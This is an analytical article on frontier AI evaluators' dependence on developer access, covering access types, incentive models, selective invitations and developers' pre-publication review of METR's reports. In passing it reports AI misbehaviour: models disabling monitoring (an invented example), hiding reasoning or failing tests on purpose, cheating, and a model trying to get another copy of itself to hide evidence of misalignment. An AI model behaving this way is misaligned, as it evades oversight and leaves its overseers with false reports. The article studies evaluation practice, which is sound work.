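# Access dependence among evaluators of frontier AI models and its effect on critical reporting

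## What evaluators need from developers and how access can be withdrawn

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Outside researchers test these models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and most of this work requires access from the developer, the company that trained the model. The developer may refuse, narrow or end that access, and an evaluator that hopes to test next year's model will have to ask again. Access dependence is this need for future access from the same company the evaluator is reporting on. The worry is that such an evaluator will understate a critical finding, publish it late or leave it out.

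Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for problematic behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Still others examine the developer's own safety procedures. The results can lead a developer to make the model decline certain requests or to postpone a release. They often appear in the system card, the report a company publishes alongside a new model, though sometimes with little detail on how the testers reached them.

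### The evaluators and their audience

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how well models can act on their own and how far they can speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, has been examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as their makers intend. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons. Commercial firms also take part. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations, and the consultancy Accenture has begun to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

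The two government bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the US institute that covered testing of new models before and after release. That November, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025, the US institute authorised the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, also under a voluntary scheme. Scale AI told developers in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that they could choose whether to share their results with the government. Other countries also have institutes, and UK AISI (2026) reported that their network had completed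 its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators.

The developer is usually the first audience for an evaluation. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, says that assessments are used to confirm a company's own safety claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise that the company lacks. Governments and the public come next, and they have few other ways to check a developer's claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and conclusions. Outsiders must then rely on the evaluator's report in place of information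 they will never see, so omissions from the report do more harm.

### What only the developer can supply

Evaluators can test a released model through its public service without the developer's permission, and some companies publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, so that anyone can run it. METR labels each evaluation on its website either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 entries dated between March 2023 and September 2026, only three carry the second label, and all three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with public weights. The other 19 involved the company in some way. This seems hard to avoid for the leading American models, because the most informative kinds of access are available only inside the developer.

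Evaluators first need early access, because tests that finish before release can still change the decision to release the model or the safeguards released with it. If testing starts after release, the public is already exposed to any risks it finds. There is disagreement about how early access should begin. Until recently, outside testers often received the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor months before any outsider sees it. With access to earlier checkpoints, evaluators can investigate when a bad tendency first appeared and which stage of training produced it.

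Evaluators of dangerous skills also want a version of the model that does not refuse. Developers train models to decline requests for help with weapons or hacking, so when a model refuses, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task. Someone who steals the weights or talks the model out of its refusals could use any such ability. SecureBio tested two versions of the same OpenAI model for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, one representative of the planned launch and a "railfree" variant. The launch version set new highs on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. The railfree variant beat every earlier model on a test of DNA synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic sequences. It also identified an approach that evaded certain screening systems, though SecureBio said a malicious actor would find the approach inconvenient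 in practice. An evaluator with only the launch version measures the model and its safeguards together and cannot tell how much each contributes to safety.

The raw chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers commonly show customers only a summary of it, or none of it. The full text can reveal whether a model recognised that it was being tested or failed a task on purpose, both of which are hard to establish from the answer alone. Evaluators' need for this text has become pressing as models get better at spotting tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that his field was losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe no one is watching. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model may not write down everything that drives its behaviour. Apollo Research therefore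 treated the visibility of this reasoning as a separate question at OpenAI.

Evaluators need high usage limits because low ones restrict what a capability test can find. A model may fail a long hacking task nine times and succeed on the tenth, and it may do better with different instructions or tools. An evaluator with a low limit may see only the early failures and report that the model lacks an ability it shows rarely. These tests also use a lot of computing power, and METR, for example, does not pay the full cost because developers supply the computing power.

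Internal documents and conversations with staff can answer questions that prompting a model cannot, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where employees use a model, or how managers responded the last time an alarm went off. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its assessors would receive, as each evaluation required, checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with the engineers responsible. Anthropic went further in some respects. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and internal tools. Interviews are most useful when the evaluator chooses whom to interview. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*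 (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff and for access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work. Researchers have proposed formal levels for the depth of such access.

### Early access was thin, and it was revocable

These arrangements are recent. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, and many people took the work for an audit. In 2024 METR said that the work had been informal pilots or research collaborations, and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release. METR also said that it had lacked the access a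 proper evaluation requires. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4 testing confirms this: the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for specific tasks), and they never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions they tested.

An outside count based on public information found little improvement by 2024. It identified one recent case in which a company gave an evaluator of dangerous capabilities access before release. Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI, but the access was rated minimal. METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, which is consistent with its own list, where there are no entries between 17 March 2023 and 7 August 2024. The count was strict in excluding red-teaming, in which invited experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Google had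 let several outside groups probe Gemini 1.5 Pro for weeks with the safety filters turned down or off. The count could also have missed private arrangements that companies had not disclosed.

Later entries on METR's list show much more testing since then, but developers still decide whether it happens. NPR reported that, as of October 2026, no law required developers to submit to outside evaluation. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that only legal mandates would change the balance of power.

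A developer can also withdraw access it has granted. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, sabotage and willingness to assist misuse, and each gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters. Techzine reported that August that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the decision had nothing to do with the tests. Because this was a dispute between competitors and not punishment for a report, it is not evidence that developers retaliate against critics. It does show that access of the kind evaluators use rested on contract terms and that one party could end it. Unlike OpenAI, a nonprofit that exists to test other companies' models has no other business to fall back on if it loses access.

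### How access shrinks without a refusal

The public record contains few cases of developers openly revoking access. More often, access gets worse gradually, and the most visible loss is time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now had days with a model where they once had weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The most exact figures come from SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model. The voluntary standard AEF-1, which SecureBio's own assessment rules build on, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit but ended up with four.

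Researchers told Axios that they often share a single endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests, with other testers, and that the developer caps its use. They hit the cap quickly and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before the release date. A short testing window makes this worse because evaluators cannot compensate for the slower pace by testing for more days.

The scope of access can narrow while an agreement stays in force. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, in evaluations and in internal use. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope as part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer,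 Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had turned down, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. If Meinke is right, the loss is serious, because records of one training run cannot establish what models do when employees use them. The other assessors accepted limits from the start. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. It also reports that Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that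 OpenAI has approved in advance.

Slow replies can limit an evaluation without drawing attention. If a developer takes two days to answer a question about a broken tool, an evaluator with a four-day window loses half of it. The cause may be innocent. A participant in METR's early work with Anthropic recalled that the company was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for the testers, and that both organisations kept changing their contact persons. A developer also does not have to announce or explain a decision not to invite an evaluator back. A system card may name the groups that tested the model, but readers cannot tell who else asked for access and got no reply.

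None of these cases shows a developer cutting access because it disliked a finding. The race to release models and the high cost of computing power could each shorten a testing window without any ill will. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes short windows and limited connections to the work being voluntary. Because companies choose to give access, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." To an evaluator, a penalty and an ordinary scheduling problem would look the same.

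Access dependence is easy to confuse with pressure from payment or personal ties. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small assessors can come to rely on fees from the companies whose products they examine. An evaluator's staff may also have friends at the developer or hope to work there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the AEF-1 standard, treats future access as a separate problem from job offers, family ties and donors' investments, and argues that the standard cannot address it. The distinction matters for METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has disclosed, in a statement that NPR quoted, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

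## How the need for future access can change a report

An evaluator can soften a report without the developer asking. Suppose an evaluator tests a model before release and finds that the model sometimes switches off the software monitoring it. The evaluator expects the developer to dislike this finding, because journalists will write about it and the launch may be delayed. It also expects to need access to the developer's next model in a few months. It could write that the model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs and that the safeguard failed, or that the model occasionally behaved irregularly under artificial conditions. Both accounts are true, but the milder one poses less risk to the evaluator's future access.

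The evaluator in this example may change its report because it believes candour might reduce its future access, even though nobody has threatened it. That belief may be wrong, but the evaluator gets little evidence that could correct it, because it can't tell a penalty from a scheduling problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have considerable leverage over the contract and that future access depends on good relations, so evaluators "may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize continued access." The paper adds that public reports of safety incidents can provoke a media backlash, which could lead developers to obscure information and evaluators to soften their conclusions. Auditors in other industries face similar pressures, but mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators partly offset them.

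Brundage and colleagues argue from incentives. They do not estimate how common softened reports are, and their one citation in the passage is for the media backlash. Researchers have measured a comparable bias among stock analysts, who depend on company managers for information. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have first-hand knowledge of these relationships, although the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

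The idea that dependence on access puts pressure on what evaluators report is older than frontier AI testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, take it from a 2021 article by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure face this pressure even without explicit censorship. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them had at most partial independence. Free credits from a provider counted as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. These results cover who controls the resources, so they cannot show whether anyone softened a report.

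### A simple model of the choice

A small model makes the trade-off easier to examine. It is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Let p1 be the evaluator's estimate of the chance that it loses access after a candid report, and p0 the same chance after a softened one. V is the value of future access to the evaluator, q is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and L is the loss of reputation if that happens. Softening pays when:

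(p1 − p0) × V > q × L

The left side is the access the evaluator can expect to save by softening its report, and the right side is the reputation it can expect to lose.

Suppose the evaluator tests one model a year and each future evaluation is worth 10 units to it. Each year of delay reduces that value by a fifth (a discount factor of 0.8), because distant evaluations are less certain to happen. Next year's evaluation is worth 8 units today, and the following year's is worth 6.4. The series adds up to 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), so V = 40.

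If future access is worth 40 units to an evaluator and a candid report raises the chance of losing it by 15 percentage points, softening the report gains the evaluator 0.15 × 40 = 6 units. With a 10% chance of exposure and a reputational loss of 30 units, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, so the evaluator does better by softening. If the chance of exposure rises to 30%, the expected loss is 9 units and the evaluator does better by being candid. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the chance of exposure is 20%.

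A mild suspicion that candour threatens access is enough to give an evaluator a reason to soften its report. With a 10% chance of exposure, the evaluator benefits from softening if it thinks candour adds more than 7.5 percentage points to its risk of losing access, and few evaluators could estimate such a risk to within 7.5 points.

Exposure also deters softening less when it comes late. If the softening is exposed only after two years, the loss of 30 units is equivalent to 30 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 19.2 units today. Even with a 30% chance of exposure, the expected loss is then 5.76 units, slightly less than the gain of 6, so the evaluator again gains by softening the report.

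In practice q may be low, because the confidential access that makes an evaluation informative also prevents outsiders from checking it. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the precise test conditions or whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings. Many evaluations also use private prompts and particular software settings that the report does not fully describe, which makes them very hard for others to repeat.

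The model leaves out conscience. Many evaluators chose this work because they worry about dangerous AI, and they would care deeply about the harm an understated finding could cause. The model also treats softening as a single yes-or-no decision, whereas an author can soften a report one adjective at a time, with little risk of exposure at each step.

The need for future access can influence a report without anyone deliberately weighing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors paid by their clients may be biased, consciously or unconsciously, towards results that suit the client. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. An evaluator under mild pressure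 may sincerely come to find the gentler interpretation of its data more convincing.

### Where softening can enter

An evaluator can soften a finding through its wording and in other ways. The table continues the invented example of the model that disables its monitoring.

| Point in the work | Candid choice | Softer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ask to study how the company uses the model internally | Study only the version that customers will receive |
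| Choice of tests | Give the model tasks that it could finish faster without monitoring | Give it general hacking exercises |
| Threshold for concern | Count any unprompted attempt as a failure of the safeguard | Report a failure only above 20% of runs |
| Headline | The model disabled its monitoring in 12% of runs | The model completed most runs without incident |
| Tone | A serious failure | An area for further work |
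| Timing | Report before the developer decides on release | Report some weeks after the launch |
| Decision to publish | Publish the finding | Tell the developer privately |

Scope and choice of tests are the hardest to check, because readers can't see what an omitted test would have found. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. An evaluator can therefore produce a mild report by accepting the scope it is offered, or by not asking for something it expects the developer to refuse. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture. Lack of access could explain this, but so could reluctance to raise a subject on which a bad result would embarrass the people who arrange the access.

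An evaluator that does not write down its threshold for concern before testing can raise it after seeing the results, perhaps without noticing, and leave no record of the change. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and their criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit.

Headline and tone matter because many findings allow two readings. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. A typical result is "the model does x under conditions y". Worried readers focus on x, while relaxed readers focus on y and object that the testers asked for the behaviour. An evaluator can make a finding sound reassuring, while still reporting every fact, by opening with the artificial conditions. Leicht, writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model,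 also observed that evaluators rarely recommended whether to release a model. Without a recommendation, readers have to judge from the tone how serious the evaluator thinks a finding is.

When no report appears, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the cause was a clause in the contract, a lack of time or the evaluator's own caution. Most evaluations take place under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public and regulators rarely see the terms that govern publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, acknowledges that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the project. METR offered the participating companies a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. Because METR disclosed these choices, readers can allow for them when they judge the report.

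Every softer choice in the table can also have a good reason. A four-day window may leave no time for a broader scope, and publishing some details would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, and these corrections will sometimes make a report milder. A choice counts as softening only if the evaluator's evidence supported a stronger statement, and outsiders rarely have that evidence.

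### Selection can make reports milder although nobody changes a word

Published reports can become milder even if every evaluator writes what it believes. Evaluators differ in how readily they raise an alarm and how bluntly they write. A developer that decides each year whom to invite can invite only the lenient ones back.

Suppose a developer works with five harsh and five lenient evaluators. Each year it drops each harsh evaluator with probability 0.3 and keeps all the lenient ones. On average, 3.5 harsh evaluators remain after one year, about 2.5 after two and about 1.7 after three. Their share of the group falls from half to about a quarter, or to about 17% if the developer replaces those it dropped with lenient evaluators. Someone who read all the reports from those years could reasonably conclude that the models had become safer. The rate of 0.3 is a guess, since developers do not publish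 lists of the evaluators they stopped inviting.

A developer can select against critical evaluators without planning to silence them, because its staff may find a blunt evaluator slow or tiring to work with. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, they say that the two groups often share professional and social networks and hold similar views about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". A developer that invites people it knows and trusts would then tend to invite people who share its staff's views, before any of them has written a report.

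Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may become rubber stamps, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. That warning is about payment, but a nonprofit that charges no fee still competes with others for early access.

Developers also decide whether to take part in outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while the involvement of Meta, Mistral and xAI was more variable. If companies that expect bad results tend to stay away, the published reports will leave out some of the worst cases.

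The field's small size limits developers' choice of evaluators for now. Apollo Research and SecureBio each have their own speciality, so a developer that dropped one would have trouble finding a substitute, and outsiders might notice the gap. Evaluators lose some of this protection as new firms enter the market. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, brings in people from outside the usual social circle, but it also gives Anthropic more evaluators to choose from.

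### Restraint in the public interest

An evaluator that isn't worried about its own access may still soften a report because it fears that harsh criticism would discourage developers from inviting any evaluators. A company that publishes detailed safety information gives critics evidence to examine, while one that publishes nothing may escape attention. If criticism falls mainly on the more open company, its managers have a reason to disclose less.

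Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, described this motive in a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems. When the host raised the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, which rated the model a medium biological risk without much detail, Barnes replied that she wanted to avoid "penalising for more transparency" and did not want to pick on OpenAI's safety team, which she said was working very hard. She criticised the company anyway, taking the system card as a sign that evaluation frameworks in general were inadequate and later saying that OpenAI's reports had not clearly separated what a model could do before safeguards from what it could do after them. She added that other companies were worse. Her restraint changed the emphasis of her criticism but not its substance. The same motive can influence written reports, as METR's *Brief independent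 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges about its own drafting.

In the model, this motive increases V because the evaluator counts everyone's access, not only its own. Suppose five evaluators each have future access worth 40 units, or 200 in total, and a candid report adds only 5 percentage points to the chance that the developer stops inviting outsiders. Softening the report then saves an expected 0.05 × 200 = 10 units. This exceeds the expected loss from exposure, which is 3 units at a 10% chance of exposure and 9 units at 30%. A public-spirited evaluator may therefore keep softening reports under scrutiny that would deter a selfish one. Rules about fees, shareholdings and future jobs do not address this motive, since the evaluator has nothing personal to gain.

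The case for restraint has some merit. Brundage and colleagues also think that a media backlash could lead developers to hide information, which developers can do while access is voluntary. But the public benefits from access only through what evaluators report. If every evaluator holds back to protect access for all, the public gets more evaluations but learns less from each. Readers also have no say in the decision and will assume that the report is candid. An evaluator worried about unfair comparisons can instead state plainly what the less open companies have failed to disclose. Restraint is easiest to defend when it affects only tone, since a kind sentence about a team does readers little harm. Leaving out a finding can mislead them about whether a model is safe.

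### When candour pays

Several incentives work in the opposite direction. An evaluator that nobody trusts has little to offer, and donors may stop supporting it. METR, which relies on donations, calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its "highest priority". Leicht warns that evaluations will lose support as a basis for policy if they look like part of the companies' publicity. For an organisation with no other business, L could be very large.

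But a large L deters softening only if there is a real chance of exposure. If q is 1% and softening saves 6 units of access, the reputational loss would have to exceed 600 units to make candour the better choice, twenty times the loss assumed above. Credibility therefore protects candour best where someone else can check the finding, such as a second evaluator with comparable access. The chance of exposure also depends on the kind of finding. Users may discover soon after release that an evaluator understated a model's hacking ability, but the public may never find out that it understated a weakness in the company's internal monitoring.

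A developer gains little from an endorsement that nobody believes. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers, investors and insurers need trustworthy verification before they can rely on AI where the stakes are high. If an insurer refused to cover a company without a credible audit, the company would have reason to choose an evaluator known for being strict. A candid report could then improve the evaluator's chance of being invited back. For this to work, insurers and customers must be able to tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, and they must be willing to refuse cover or business to developers without a credible audit. A developer that only wants to name an outside tester in its system card can use a lenient evaluator just as well.

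Competition between developers can also protect critical evaluators. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access. If either company then expelled a critic, it would look bad beside its rival. This discourages open expulsion, but does much less to prevent shorter testing windows or slower replies, which outsiders rarely see. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the new arrangements.

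An evaluator is also less vulnerable if it works with several developers. If its 40 units of future access came in equal parts from four companies, a candid report about one of them would endanger only 10 units. Softening the report would then save 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units, less than the expected loss of 3, so candour would be the better choice even at a 10% chance of exposure. But if the other three companies also came to regard the evaluator as hostile, all 40 units would again be at stake.

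Leicht's account of the market suggests that evaluators face pressure to exaggerate some findings. Reports that a new model can do something alarming attract the media, and they can please the developer because a dangerous skill implies a powerful product. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in their system cards. On this view, evaluators are more likely to soften findings about weak safeguards, misleading safety claims or careless internal procedures than scores for raw ability. The exception is a capability result that would oblige the developer to delay a release or pay for stronger protections, since such a result would be as unwelcome as criticism of its safeguards.

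## What developers may change before a report is published

An evaluator can soften a report before the developer sees it, and the developer may also have a contractual right to change the draft. Evaluators who receive confidential information often sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may allow pre-publication review, which gives the developer the right to see the report before release and to comment on it, redact it or approve it. These rights vary greatly in strength, so a reader who does not know which of them applied cannot tell how freely the evaluator wrote.

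### Five powers over a draft

The weakest power a developer can have is advance notice. The developer receives the report some days early and can prepare a reply or fix a fault, but it cannot change the text. In the earlier invented example of a model that disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs, the reader still gets that figure, the test conditions and the evaluator's opinion, though the developer may have published a more favorable account first.

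A right to comment lets the developer point out mistakes and argue for other wording, but the evaluator decides what to publish. The developer might show that a broken test caused three of the 12 cases, and correcting this would make the report better. It might also ask the evaluator to call the failure a limitation. The contract does not oblige the evaluator to agree, though an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may find a polite request hard to refuse. Readers can't tell what the comments changed unless the evaluator also releases its first draft.

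A developer with the right to redact confidential material can delete facts it supplied in confidence. It might remove the description of the monitoring software but leave in the 12 runs. The reader then learns how often the safeguard failed but not why, though marks in the text may show where something is missing. How much the reader loses depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers results from an unreleased model, the developer can also remove the 12%, and the reader has only the evaluator's word that the safeguard is unreliable.

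Under a right of approval, evaluators cannot publish a report until the developer agrees. The developer can withhold approval without identifying a secret, either by objecting to a conclusion or by not answering. Readers can infer from a published report that the developer accepted its text. A series of such reports can still mislead, even if none of them was edited. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them critical, and the developer refuses to approve two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reports, one of them critical, so the share of critical reports falls from 30% to 12.5%.

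The strongest power a developer can have is to forbid an evaluator from revealing that the evaluation took place. If the developer only refuses to approve the report, the evaluator may still be able to announce that it tested the model and cannot publish the results, which invites awkward questions. If the evaluator cannot announce even that, readers have no way to tell a suppressed evaluation from one that never happened.

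METR's 2023 pilots came close to this end of the scale because METR had no right to publish. The public learned about the GPT-4 work from OpenAI's system card, so OpenAI chose what to disclose.

### OpenAI's right of approval

METR published much more about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, including a "note on independence" about the review process. The evaluation relied partly on an "assurance checklist", in which a developer answers questions to confirm facts that testers cannot easily check, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

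METR employee Lucas Sato later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. His list includes no test scores, but readers cannot see all of the checklist, where they depend most on what OpenAI told METR.

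OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of its work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released to the public. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had set the scope of the review in advance. It wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

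METR disclosed one material edit to the summary it published in October 2025. It had urged OpenAI to set out clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, the only high-urgency recommendation that METR did not class as implemented. In describing OpenAI's response, METR had compared the company's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, so readers cannot see how OpenAI's treatment of the criteria changed between draft and publication.

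METR's published report kept the criticism that OpenAI claimed to have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but had not shared them or the reasoning behind them. The report also kept a table that counts eight of the 17 recommendations as incorporated, although OpenAI wrote in its model card that it had incorporated nine.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, followed in November 2025. It includes a table that pairs each of METR's key assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. For one assumption, the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. That assumption supported a forecast of the longest software tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that OpenAI's models might complete half the time by April 2026. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similar models internally for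 60 days before release. Its worst-case forecast was 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. METR had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything, and it wrote that the confidential information later made it more confident in the limit. Readers can follow the method and see which step relies on confidential information, but they cannot assess that information.

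A footnote to the same report sets out the legal position, which METR repeated in June 2026 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and would not change its conclusions about risk. Legally, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR was free to publish anything based only on public information. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

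Either side can end the understanding, so it matters what OpenAI has allowed to be published. Some of it is unflattering. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also mentioned OpenAI's reports of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. But METR took the detection of this behaviour as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring, and it did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had little reason to block such a report, so allowing it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a finding that threatened a release.

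### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has used a different arrangement, in which the company writes a risk assessment and METR reviews it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models autonomously taking harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's review.

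METR saw the report both with and without redactions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
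- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR found them justified on balance, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing evidence on how far Claude Opus 4 surpassed an earlier model. In response, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training computation, but it did not publish the estimate.

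The exchange of drafts also exposed a mistake by Anthropic. The company had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

However, revising a report can make the published review of it milder. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems, so METR had no reason to keep objecting to them, but readers could not see how METR had assessed the original report.

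When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it published one review of the report as first received and another of a revised version. It directed readers to the first review (METR, 2026). An appendix lists the objections that METR dropped after the revision, including two significant and six minor ones. Readers can therefore compare METR's judgement before and after Anthropic responded.

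METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discusses five redacted passages. METR thought that disclosing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though it believed that part of one could be published with little downside. METR reworded one minor objection that would have revealed too much about differences in training between two models. Anthropic also held a general veto over the review, which METR attributed to the pilot stage of the process. METR wanted future reviews to allow only redactions.

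Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way. This weakened the veto in practice, because outsiders could have asked what had happened if the review never appeared.

The same terms covered a harsher review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Employees had estimated the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this answer is compatible with a risk anywhere from zero to 50%.

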